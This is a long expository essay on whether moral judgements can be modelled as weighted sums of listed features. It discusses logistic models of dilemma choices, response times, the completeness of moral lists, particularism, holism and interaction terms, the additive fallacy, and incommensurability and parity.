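The model had more trouble with varied cases. Sivill applied it to 20 dilemmas from another study, on subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose as Sivill added up to seven features, then fell with more. With eleven, the fitting procedure broke down. Sivill attributes this to sparse data, since the model can learn little about a feature that is absent from most cases. The peak at seven therefore reflects a limit of the method on this dataset and is little evidence of how many considerations people weigh.

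Weighted sums also predict well outside driving. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, from one study with 15 participants and another with 40. They fitted a separate model to each participant, training it on 70 per cent of that person's answers. The ordinary logistic weighted sum averaged 90 per cent accuracy in the first study and 89 per cent in the second. A small neural network averaged 89 and 86 per cent, and the paper's own, more flexible model averaged 90 per cent in both. With four or five features per patient, extra complexity barely improved accuracy.

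### Uncertain predictions and slow answers

Kim and colleagues take the link between uncertain predictions and slow answers as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas. They measured the certainty of a prediction by its distance from one half, which is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 in the car example. They excluded answers that took more than 120 seconds, because people could leave the screen and come back. They had not used response times to fit the weights, so the fitting did not guarantee this link.

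The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, explains why uncertain choices should be slow. In this model, evidence for the two options builds up noisily over time, and a person answers once the balance reaches a threshold on either side. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the usual assumption that evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger. In the simplest version of the model, a decision with a 98 per cent chance of going one way takes on average about half as long as an even one, excluding the time needed to look at the screen and click. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a simple version of the model gives exactly the logistic formula if response times are ignored. The model can therefore account for both Kim and colleagues' choice rule and the slow answers.

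*Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments* offers some independent support for this. People judged experimental treatments with different risks and benefits, and generally took longer over harder decisions. Those who chose the treatment did so faster when it was more likely to cure the patient, but a lower risk of harm had no clear effect on their speed. Response times may therefore reflect some considerations better than others.

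Kim and colleagues suggested using response times to learn weights faster, and Kim's 2018 master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, explores the idea. Response times could also help distinguish inner conflict from disagreement between groups, since people who feel torn should answer more slowly than people who are confident but disagree with each other. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average difference in utility across people with different preferences.

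### What the model assumes

The model rests on four main assumptions:

- **The features are given in advance.** Kim and colleagues fixed the 18 features before fitting any weights, and left it to future work to learn them from data.
- **The features add up.** Each one contributes its number times its weight, whatever else is true of the case.
- **The features share one scale.** A large enough gain on one feature can make up for a loss on any other, because the model reduces everything to what Flanigan and Si call a "single score difference".
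- **People in a group resemble one another.** Their weights cluster around a common mean, so one member's answers are evidence about another's weights.

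## Whether a list of moral considerations can be complete

The weighted-sum model starts from features that somebody has chosen. If people weigh something those features do not record, better weights cannot make up for the omission. The question of whether a finite list could cover everything people weigh predates these models. Philosophers have argued over how many basic moral values there are, and over whether morality can be put into rules at all.

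### What makes a list sufficient

A list of features is *sufficient* for a domain if no two cases in the domain match on every feature yet draw different judgements. Write F(c) for the features of a case c, and J(c) for the judgement of it, which may be one person's verdict or the share of a group who approve. The list is sufficient if, for any two cases a and b in the domain,

if F(a) = F(b), then J(a) = J(b).

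Whether a list of features is sufficient does not depend on how the model combines them. If a weighted sum of the features in a sufficient list predicts badly, a better formula can fix the problem, but no formula can make predictions from an insufficient list exact.

Suppose that a model of everyday dilemmas records whether someone broke a promise and how much harm followed, but not how the promise came about. In one case Ben promised freely, and 30 per cent of people approve of his breaking the promise. In another, equally common case, someone threatened Ben until he promised, and 80 per cent approve. The cases look identical to the model, so it must return the same number, p, for both. Its average squared error is

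½(0.8 − p)² + ½(0.3 − p)².

The error is smallest when p is 0.55, which is 0.25 away from each true figure, where it equals 0.25² = 0.0625. Only a feature for how Ben came to promise would reduce it further, not more respondents, different weights or a neural network.

In general, the lowest error a model can reach is the variance of people's judgements among cases it cannot distinguish, averaged over the domain. This average can hide a serious omission. If only one broken promise in 100 involved a threat, the best single answer would be 30.5 per cent and the error would fall to about 0.0025, but the model would still be wrong by almost 50 percentage points whenever there was a threat.

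A list of moral considerations can be sufficient even if it omits one, provided that the omitted consideration never varies in the domain or can be inferred from the recorded features.

Most philosophers in this debate accept *supervenience*, the thesis that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If they are right, a list of unlimited length could be complete, because a full non-moral description of every case would be enough to fix the right verdicts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such descriptions are not moral principles, since they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The dispute is about whether a list that someone could write down and use can be complete.

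The dispute is also mostly about what makes acts right, whereas a predictive model has to match what people think. Such a model needs no feature for a genuine value that everyone overlooks, but it does need one for looks if many people favour the good-looking, even though no serious moral theory would list looks. Arguments about values matter to the model only to the extent that people's judgements respond to those values.

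### One value or many

*Monism* is the view that there is only one basic moral value, such as well-being. *Foundational pluralism* is the view that there are several, and that none reduces to another or to a shared one. Monists can still accept that people choose between many values, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty, if each matters because it contributes to the one basic value. *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this *non-foundational pluralism*.

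The best-known pluralist list comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 named seven duties:

- keeping promises
- making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude
- justice
- doing good to others
- improving oneself
- not harming others

Ross called these *prima facie duties*, meaning that each always counts in favour of an act, but another may outweigh it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, an unjust act might still be right if it saved Holland from flooding. The same entry describes how further duties derive from the basic ones. For example, a father may have a duty to go to London to see his son, but only because he promised to. A short list can therefore cover many situations, though Ross did not claim that his was complete.

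Later pluralists gave other reasons for thinking that there are several values. Isaiah Berlin argued that ultimate values such as liberty and equality conflict, and used this conflict to defend a liberal state. Bernard Williams argued that someone who makes the right choice can still reasonably regret what the other option offered, which is hard to explain if the options differed only in how much of the same thing they offered. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is a single property of goodness. A good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways, and according to Thomson it makes no sense to call a book good unless it is good in some particular way.

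Monists can reply to at least the argument from regret. Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. Giving the ten is better, but the first person then gets nothing, and one can regret that without believing in a second value. The encyclopedia's entry on value pluralism answers that this is not a moral loss, because for a monist only the total matters morally, and considers the two sides to be at an impasse.

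Monists also argue that their view explains more, since a list alone does not explain why the items on it are values. Patricia Marino responds that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if there really are several values. The monist's single value may also be a list, since "well-being" could easily be a name for pleasure, health and achievement taken together.

This dispute matters less to a modeller than it might seem, for the same reason as the dispute over whether all wrongs are harms. Nobody can observe well-being directly in a case, so a monist's model may need as many features as a pluralist's.

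### From several values to a missing one

Pluralism suggests an argument that any measured list may leave something out:

1. There are several basic moral values, and none reduces to another.
2. Nothing shows that anyone has found them all.
3. A measured list contains only what researchers chose to include.
4. So a measured list may omit something that people weigh.

The first premise alone does not establish the conclusion, because a list can be complete even if no item on it is a version of another. Chess, for example, has exactly six kinds of piece, none of them a version of another. Ross's seven duties could likewise be all there are. Moral foundations theorists borrowed their range of possible totals from Berlin, who thought the number of human values was finite.

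The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is plausible because Ross left his list of duties open and the psychologists who developed the questionnaires do not treat their lists as final either. But the lack of proof that a list is complete is not evidence that anything is missing from it.

The first premise, pluralism, removes one guarantee that a list is complete. If there were one basic value and researchers could measure it directly, they would know that a list with one item was enough. In practice, monists rarely have this guarantee either. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers by Cullity and Holton, Richard Holton notes that utilitarians, who judge acts by the pleasure and pain they cause, cannot reach a verdict from a list of pleasures and pains alone. They must also assume that the list contains all of them, so omissions are a concern even if pluralism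 is false.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a list *may* omit something. It applies equally to a list of five features and a list of 500, and it doesn't establish how much an omission would matter. A stronger conclusion would require either empirical tests for omissions or an argument that no list could be enough.

### Whether morality can be codified

McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules can capture an adult's moral outlook. However carefully someone wrote the rules, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong even to the person who wrote them. That person need not have changed their mind, because the rules never fully expressed what he or she thought.

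McDowell replaces rules with something like perception. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, but this takes more than attention to feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right. If a friend is in trouble while a pleasant party is going on, several facts could guide what one does, and a good person sees the friend's trouble as the one that matters. McDowell denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation.

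McDowell rejects as a prejudice the objection that people who judge consistently must be following some rule, even if they cannot state it. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone asked to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The numbers up to 1,000 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit other rules, so we can never infer from past behaviour a hidden rule that guarantees the next step. According to McDowell, people rely instead on a shared sense of which things are similar, which comes from a common human nature and way of life. Pupils learn morality in the same way. They see a few examples, hear some talk about why these were the right things to do, and go on to new cases by themselves.

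This removes one reason for believing that there must be a moral formula, but it does not show that there is none, since "add 2" is itself a formula. There can also be rules where people see the answer at once. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism and generalism cites the reply that people can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules. McDowell's claim that exceptions will always turn up rests mainly on its plausibility and on Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

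Part of the difficulty may come from the vocabulary of the list. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects but don't form a category in physics, because physics doesn't deal with purposes. A list of masses, materials and shapes would be a poor guide to whether something is a tin opener, but the single feature "for opening tins" is enough to decide almost every case. In the same way, "cruel" or "a betrayal" may capture what no list of physical facts could. Modellers can use features like these, as Yudkin and colleagues did by having human coders label forum posts for violations of privacy. But then the coders supply much of the moral perception, and the model only combines their labels.

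*Moral particularists* are philosophers who reject or play down moral principles. As Berker explains in *Particular Reasons*, they hold that no finite number of principles would be enough for morality, whether seven, 27 or 207. Holton's exact statement of the claim is that there is no finite set of finite principles that, given a full non-moral description of any act, yields a moral verdict if and only if the verdict is true. Both uses of "finite" are needed because supervenience would otherwise allow an infinite list of cases with their verdicts, or a single infinitely long principle that contained them all.

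The argument for this claim is that one can always imagine a further fact that reverses the verdict. For example, one should not kill, but one may kill in self-defence. Another fact could reverse that second verdict, and so on without end.

Holton does not conclude that principles are useless. There may be no single set of principles that yields every true verdict, yet for each true verdict there may be some set that yields it. Holton compares this with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all and only the truths, although every truth follows from some set of axioms. To make moral arguments valid, Holton adds a premise named "That's it", which states that no further facts or principles overturn the verdict:

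1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

If the killing is in self-defence, the third line is false and the argument fails, but the principle in the second line still stands.

The comparison with arithmetic helps explain Holton's view, but it does not support the claim that exceptions never end, because Gödel had a proof, whereas particularists rely on being able to think of another exception each time. The encyclopedia's entry on moral particularism describes such a dispute about promises. A promise is a reason to act, provided that the act is not immoral, the promise was not made under duress, and so on. According to the entry, these conditions have no obvious end, but people will eventually run out of new exceptions to suggest. That might mean that the list is complete, or only that people are too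 tired to think of more.

### Whether finite learners need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They accept that new facts can keep reversing a verdict. Someone may think an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. They deny that this leaves morality without a pattern.

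Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People have finite minds and learn moral words from a finite number of examples, yet they can apply those words correctly to new cases. According to the argument, the best explanation is that the cases have something in common and that learners have picked it up.

The common element may be complicated. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second both involve winning, the second and third both involve a ball, and the third and fourth both involve teams. No single one of these features is shared by all four games, but every game involves winning or a ball or teams. The common element in right acts could likewise be a long list of features joined by "or".

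Jay Garfield objects that the pattern must be short and clear enough for people to learn, in which case someone should have stated it by now. Nobody has done so convincingly, even for "game". McDowell raised a related difficulty in 1979. Pupils learn remarkably much from very few examples, and supposing that they work out a universal formula from those examples does not make this less remarkable.

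Neither objection is decisive against a predictive model. Fluent speakers follow patterns of grammar they cannot state, so the lack of a formula for "right" proves little. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism could give scientific grounds for expecting someone to continue a series in the usual way. He argues that such a mechanism would not explain what makes the next step correct, but a model that only predicts judgements does not have to explain that.

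The argument from finite learners does not support a short list. A brain is finite, but it may respond to countless kinds of detail in a situation. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a reason to think there is something to learn, but they do not show that 18 features, or even 500, could express it.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue for something closer to a list. According to *a matter of principle* (Schroeder, 2007), their argument starts from a person of practical wisdom, who can judge any new situation correctly when given complete information about it. This would be impossible unless there were finitely many things to check. McKeever and Ridge conclude that there are fairly few possible moral reasons and fairly few conditions that can cancel a reason. They include these conditions because they accept that a feature's moral role may change with context.

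Schroeder has two objections. The first is that people can have some moral knowledge even if no one could judge every possible new case correctly, although Schroeder finds McKeever and Ridge more convincing when they point to how readers respond to fiction. The second is based on ordinary knowledge. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be evidence for anything, and that almost anything can defeat that evidence. Yet people still know a great deal, such as that a shop is open, without first ruling out every power cut, burglary or parade that might have closed it. If they can do this without a finite checklist, moral judgement may not need one either.

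The second objection is strong. Practical wisdom could be a skill that works well in most situations but fails in very strange ones, and such a skill does not require a complete list. McKeever and Ridge make it plausible that people usually check only a few things, but those things need not be the same in every case.

### What this means for a model trained on examples

If McKeever and Ridge are right, a modeller who keeps adding well-chosen features should eventually complete the list. The model's error would fall with each feature until the only error left was due to inconsistency in people's answers.

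If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right but the pattern is long, a flexible model could still learn it from enough examples, provided that the descriptions of those examples contain the necessary information. For instance, a neural network cannot learn that threats matter if the descriptions never mention them.

On Holton's view, every prediction depends on an unstated "that's it", the assumption that nothing outside the model's features matters to the case. The model can be right whenever this assumption holds, but it cannot identify those cases from its features. Adding features would make it right more often, but there would always be more to add.

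McDowell's view is the least encouraging for a modeller. A model might do well on cases close to its examples and then fail on unfamiliar ones, and its mistakes may share nothing that the modeller could turn into a new feature. A program that receives only a row of numbers also lacks the human background that, according to McDowell, lets a pupil learn from a few examples.

No dataset can settle which of these views is true, because any finite collection of cases has a sufficient list, if only one that gives each case its own feature. In practice, it matters more how common the exceptions are. Suppose that the first omitted consideration shifts approval by 50 percentage points in one case in 100, the next does so in one case in 1,000, and each one after that is ten times rarer than the last. Even if the series never ended, the omissions together would add less than 0.003 to the squared error.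 A model with a few dozen features would then predict almost every judgement well, even if morality were impossible to codify. But if there were 300 omitted considerations, each decisive in a different 0.1% of cases, the model would miss a decisive consideration in 30% of cases.

### Lists for a narrow domain

A list of moral considerations can be too short for morality as a whole and still be sufficient for one kind of decision. Holton gives the example of a compost heap with worms in it. Adding alkaline material helps if the heap is too acidic and harms it if the heap is already alkaline. The effect depends on context, but a few facts about the material and the heap (acidity, volume and the number of worms) are enough to work out what to do.

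A list of moral considerations may be easier to complete for ranking patients for an organ than for morality as a whole. The people who make the ranking usually don't know the patients, so many of the considerations on Ross's list, such as keeping promises and returning favours, hardly arise. Waiting time, urgency and expected benefit might cover most of what is left.

The accuracy of existing models is weak evidence that a list of moral considerations is complete. Cousins and colleagues predicted choices between kidney patients well, but those patients, like the Moral Machine's characters, were descriptions built from the model's features. Real patients differ in other ways too. One may have given a kidney to a stranger ten years ago, and another may have lost an earlier transplant because the drugs were too expensive. If people would rank either patient differently for that reason, a list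 that omits it is insufficient for real patients, even if it is enough for the descriptions.

A list can also be complete by decision. A hospital may rule that only certain features count and that ethnicity, for example, never does. Some people might still judge two patients differently because of ethnicity, so the list would not be enough to predict their judgements. The remaining error would be no reason to add ethnicity to the list, because the rule is meant to exclude it. Savulescu and colleagues defend exclusions of this kind. A modeller therefore needs to decide whether a list should cover everything people weigh or everything the institution allows to count.

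Courts can work with lists that may be incomplete. Holton suggests reading each legal decision as if it contained an implicit "that's it" clause. A later court can respect the earlier decision and still rule differently by pointing to a new fact that makes the clause false. A hospital could treat a ranking program the same way, by letting doctors object that its features leave out something about a patient's situation and asking them to name it.

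## Whether considerations can be added up

A model can include every feature people weigh and still go wrong by combining those features badly. The weighted-sum model relies on the *additive assumption*, which is that a feature contributes the same amount to a judgement whatever else is true of the case. In the earlier car example, crossing illegally lowered the value of saving someone by 0.7, and it would lower it by the same amount if that person were running from an attacker.

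### An example with numbers

Suppose that a respondent scores situations, with 0 as neutral. Someone's pleasure scores +2 when nobody suffers, and someone's suffering scores −3 when nobody enjoys it. When one person takes pleasure in another's suffering, the respondent gives the whole situation −5. Addition predicts 2 − 3 = −1, which is 4 too high. An extra term corrects this:

score = 2P − 3S − 4PS

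P is 1 if somebody feels pleasure and 0 if not, and S is 1 if somebody feels suffering and 0 if not. PS is therefore 1 only when both are present. Statisticians call −4PS an *interaction term* because it makes the effect of one feature depend on the other.

Without the extra term, the model gets some choices backwards. For example, two outcomes may involve the same suffering, which somebody enjoys in only one of them. The additive model scores the outcome with the sadist −1 and the other −3, so the logistic function gives an 88 per cent chance that the respondent prefers the outcome with the sadist. The respondent's real scores are −5 and −3, which give a 12 per cent chance.

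Refitting the weights does not solve the problem. If the four possible cases are equally common, the additive formula with the smallest squared error has a constant of 1, a weight of −5 for suffering and a weight of 0 for pleasure.

| Case | Respondent's score | Sum of separate scores | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pleasure only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Suffering only | −3 | −3 | −4 |
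| Pleasure in suffering | −5 | −1 | −4 |

For this respondent, pleasure always changes the score by 2, raising it when nobody suffers and lowering it when somebody does. A modeller who looked only at the fitted weights would wrongly conclude that the respondent does not care about pleasure.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the British philosopher who has done most to develop particularism, thinks that any feature that counts for an act in one case could count against it, or not at all, in another. This view is called *holism about reasons*. In an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy notes that illegality is usually a reason not to do something, but can be a reason to do it if the law interferes in private life and one wants to protest. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is sweating from his work as a torturer.

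Dancy also distinguishes reasons from features that only affect what other features do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism illustrates the distinction with a funny remark. The last column of the table gives a formula for each role.

| Role | Example | Effect in a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The remark is funny | Adds its weight |
| Enabler | The audience will appreciate it | Without it, the reason's weight becomes 0 |
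| Defeater | The remark is also offensive | Turns the reason's weight into 0 |
| Intensifier | The mood is unduly sombre | Multiplies the reason's weight by more than 1 |

An enabler is a fact that allows a reason to count without being a reason itself. The fact that nobody threatened Ben allows his promise to count, but does not favour anything he might do. A weighted sum cannot express this, because a positive weight on "no threat" would favour every act that nobody had been threatened into, including acts that nobody had promised.

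Some generalists, the philosophers who defend moral principles, reply that such examples show only one reason outweighing another. Väyrynen notes in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that examples alone cannot settle this, because each side describes them differently. Numerical scores can narrow the dispute. If the sadist's pleasure kept its value and the suffering outweighed it, the total would be −1. If the suffering cancelled the pleasure's value, the total would be −3. A total of −5 means the pleasure made things worse.

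But −5 does not prove that the pleasure itself has become a reason against the act. Brad Hooker, a generalist, suggests in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* (1999) that the sadist's pleasure may still be a benefit, but one that it is unjust for a cruel person to receive. The pleasure would then keep its +2, and the injustice would contribute −4.

### Organic unities

G. E. Moore described a similar pattern in 1903, but in value rather than in reasons. An *organic unity* is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant individuals. Brown also discusses Immanuel Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if that person is vicious.

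Moore holds that the parts keep the value they have by themselves and that any difference belongs to the whole, so the pleasure is still worth +2 and the combination adds −4. On Dancy's account, the pleasure itself is worth −2 in this setting. Hooker's suggestion about injustice gives the same total. All three explain the same score, so more scores of the same kind cannot show which is right. A modeller who only wants to predict can use the same interaction term for all three.

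### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method to compare killing with letting die. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in with the same plan, finds the cousin already unconscious under the water, and does nothing. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

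In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to this kind of argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels must assume that a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every such pair. That would follow if an act's moral status were a sum of separate contributions, but Rachels doesn't argue that it is. Kagan adds that there could be another pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. By the same reasoning, killing would then be both worse and not worse than letting die.

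A case from Frances Kamm can give the opposite result. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it towards five others. This would mean killing five people rather than letting five die, and the bystander is clearly not free to choose between the two. Both results make sense if killing matters more in some settings than in others. For example, it might not make an act any more wrong when the agent wants the victim dead anyway, as both Smith and Jones do.

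Kamm challenges the bathtub result by suggesting that if killing one of the two men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn argues that killing and letting die differ in how much it takes to justify them, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. If Quinn is right, comparing the two bathtub cases shows how blameworthy each man is but gives little evidence about when killing is permissible.

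The same problem affects experiments on moral judgement. An experiment that changes one feature and holds the others fixed measures that feature's effect against one background. Averaging over many backgrounds, as the Moral Machine does, gives a more representative figure, but the average can hide a reversal, as it did for pleasure in the example above.

Kagan also asks why anyone should expect the factors to add and not, say, multiply. Logarithms can turn simple multiplication into addition. If one feature doubles a positive score and another triples it, their effects on the logarithm of the score add. But no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can turn the sadist example into a sum, because pleasure raises the score in one setting and lowers it in the other.

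### Describing the feature more finely

Generalists can keep addition by redefining the considerations they add. Hooker proposes that non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favour of an act and sadistic pleasure always counts against it. With weights of +2 for non-sadistic pleasure, −2 for sadistic pleasure and −3 for suffering, adding the weights gives the correct score for every case in the example. Hooker treats promises similarly, by including conditions such as the absence of coercion in the description of the promise.

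A feature for pleasure taken in suffering is better than the interaction term in one respect. If someone enjoys a picnic while a stranger is ill in another town, P and S are both 1, so the formula with the interaction term subtracts 4, just as it would if the person enjoyed the stranger's suffering. The separate feature avoids this mistake if somebody labels the cases correctly.

Dancy objects that Hooker's longer description is not really a reason. Ben's promise is a reason to act, whereas the absence of threats only guarantees that the promise counts. The objection matters for an explanatory model, but a predictive model does not need the distinction. Long descriptions create a different problem for predictive models, because a more detailed feature fits fewer cases and so gives the program fewer examples for learning its weight.

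Brown shows how far redescription can go. For almost any set of values that seems to break additivity, there are parts that add up to it. In the sadist example, four statements will do:

- Pleasure and suffering do not both occur: +3
- There is no suffering without pleasure: +1
- At least one of the two occurs: −2
- There is no pleasure without suffering: −4

In each case, exactly three of these statements are true. When somebody takes pleasure in suffering, only the first is false, and the other three give 1 − 2 − 4 = −5. The sums are also correct in the other three cases.

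Whether judgements add up therefore depends partly on the features the modeller chooses. But Brown's method does not help with prediction, because the modeller needs the scores of all four cases to calculate the four values. A redescription is useful only if its features also give the right answers in cases that nobody has scored yet.

### Adding interaction terms

Interaction terms let a modeller keep the original features. For each combination that matters, the formula gains one more weight. Pairs may not be enough, since exceptions can have exceptions. Killing in self-defence, for example, is wrong after all if the defender overreacts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. With invented weights, and with K for killing, D for self-defence and E for excessive force, this becomes

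score = −10K + 10KD − 8KDE.

Ordinary killing scores −10, killing in self-defence 0 and excessive self-defence −8. The last score uses a term for three considerations together (killing, self-defence and excessive force), and no set of terms for pairs could replace it without also changing the effect of excessive force in other settings.

The number of possible terms grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features need 20 weights, one each, but they also form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Altogether they allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A formula with a term for every pair, triple and larger group could reproduce any set of judgements, so it would give no basis for predicting the judgement of a combination that nobody had judged.

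Most combinations are also rare. If each feature appears independently in one case in ten, a dataset of 100,000 judgements contains about 1,000 with a given pair, 100 with a given triple and ten with a given set of four. Testing many combinations can also produce chance findings. If no interactions exist, a researcher who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each test should still expect nine or ten apparent interactions among the 190 pairs and 57 among the triples.

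So the modeller must leave out most of the interaction terms. A common shortcut is to look for interactions only between features that matter individually, but this would fail for the sadist, because pleasure has an average weight of zero. Theory can help more, because someone who has read about promises knows to test whether a threat changes a promise's effect before testing whether the weather does. This makes the search manageable, though it can find only the interactions that somebody thought of.

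Ignoring interactions matters more in some domains than in others. In Cousins and colleagues' kidney studies, the weighted sum did about as well as more flexible models, so strong reversals were probably uncommon.

### Defaults with listed exceptions

A third reply is to treat reasons as defaults. A default reason counts in its usual direction unless something prevents it. Pain is bad by default, for example, so an explanation is needed only when a pain is not bad. This also answers the worry that holism, by allowing any fact to be a reason in the right setting, gives killing no more moral importance than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Killing counts by default, whereas shoelace colour counts only if something makes it relevant.

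Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (2002), defends a related middle position, on which some considerations change direction between cases and others never do. If this is right, a modeller can fix the direction of some weights and check only the others for changes between cases.

In a model, a default is an ordinary weight, and each listed exception is an interaction term. A model with 20 weights and 15 exceptions has 35 parameters, compared with 210 if it had an interaction term for every pair. A Bayesian modeller can get a similar effect without a list by giving every interaction a prior centred tightly on zero, so that only strong evidence moves the estimate away from zero. However, this model will miss exceptions that are rare but decisive, because a few examples will not overcome the prior.

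Of the three replies, defaults suit a predictive model best when exceptions are few and data are limited. However, they give the model no way to handle an exception that is not on the list. A person may recognise that a promise made as part of a joke doesn't bind anyone, but the model will still give it full weight.

### What holism rules out

Dancy uses holism to argue for particularism. He argues that if reasons vary with context, principles cannot capture how they work. He supports holism partly by analogy with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who believes they have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently.

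Hooker rejects the comparison. The full reason for believing that something is red may include the belief that conditions are normal, in which case that reason does not vary with context. Reasons for action may also differ from reasons for belief. Someone who rightly breaks a promise because of an emergency still owes an apology, whereas evidence that turns out to be misleading may no longer support the belief at all. These points weaken the argument from belief, but the moral examples still have some force of their own.

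In a later paper, Hooker makes the more damaging objection that particularism would not follow even if his opponents were right about reasons and enablers. This is because, as Väyrynen explains, a principle can state the conditions under which a reason fails, as in "a promise is a reason to act unless it was given under deception or duress". Kant was not a particularist, yet he arguably thought that happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

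Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness just were non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that malice changes the value of pleasure. Researchers can build a predictive model without settling the matter, because even an accidental pattern is useful for prediction while it holds.

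To rule out every formula, particularists need a stronger claim than holism, namely that no finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker argues that this claim undermines particularism, because without a rule for how a reason affects the verdict, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means. The claim is also false when 20 yes-or-no features are enough to determine the judgement, because a table with one judgement for each of the 1,048,576 combinations is a finite rule, though an unwieldy one.

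Holism is therefore a reason against giving each feature one fixed weight, but it is compatible with some functions of a finite list of features. Nobody can collect judgements on a million combinations, so any usable function still relies on most possible interactions being absent or small.

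## Whether all considerations can be compared on one scale

Interaction terms change how features combine, but the formula still gives each option a single number. The model therefore ranks one of any two options higher unless their scores are equal, and even a small change in either score breaks a tie. If two options both score 2.5 and one improves by 0.01, that one now ranks higher. Some philosophers think that moral judgement doesn't work like this.

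### No common unit and no ranking

*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) separates two ideas that often share a name. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good, so nobody could rank them even with full information.

Incommensurable values can still be ranked. Someone may be sure that keeping a promise to a dying friend matters more than a pleasant evening, without being able to say whether it matters five times as much or fifty. A model that passes a weighted sum through a logistic function needs more than a ranking, because it converts the size of the difference into a probability. If the difference has no size, there is no basis for choosing between a prediction of 60 per cent and one of 99 per cent.

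Chang adds that things can be compared only in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable for well-being but easy to rank for financial security. Similarly, people may be able to rank two accidents by the number of deaths but not by how wrong each outcome would be. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose which outcome they preferred, so the respect in which they compared the two was up to them.

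### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for incomparability uses a small change to one option. In a dilemma described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a pupil of Jean-Paul Sartre must choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying at home to help his mother. Suppose the pupil then learns that the journey to England is slightly safer than he thought.

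1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining with the safer journey is better than joining with the original one.
3. Joining with the safer journey is still not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying had been equally good, the safer journey would have made joining better than staying.
5. So joining and staying are not equally good, and neither is better.

One reply is that the pupil doesn't know which option is better. If staying might be much better, a slightly safer journey would not settle the matter. This reply is plausible when he lacks facts, such as whether he would ever see any fighting, but less convincing if he knows all the relevant facts and still can't decide.

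Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that joining is better than staying. If so, the first and third steps would not be true, and the argument would fail. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness rules out incomparability, but the encyclopedia notes that his argument relies on a disputed principle with many proposed counterexamples. A simpler point in favour of the vagueness reply is that it needs no new relation between options, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague.

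In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the argument but denies that the three usual relations are the only ones. Chang adds a fourth, in which options are *on a par*: they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang therefore calls options "incomparable" only if none of the four relations holds between them. Chang illustrates parity with the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

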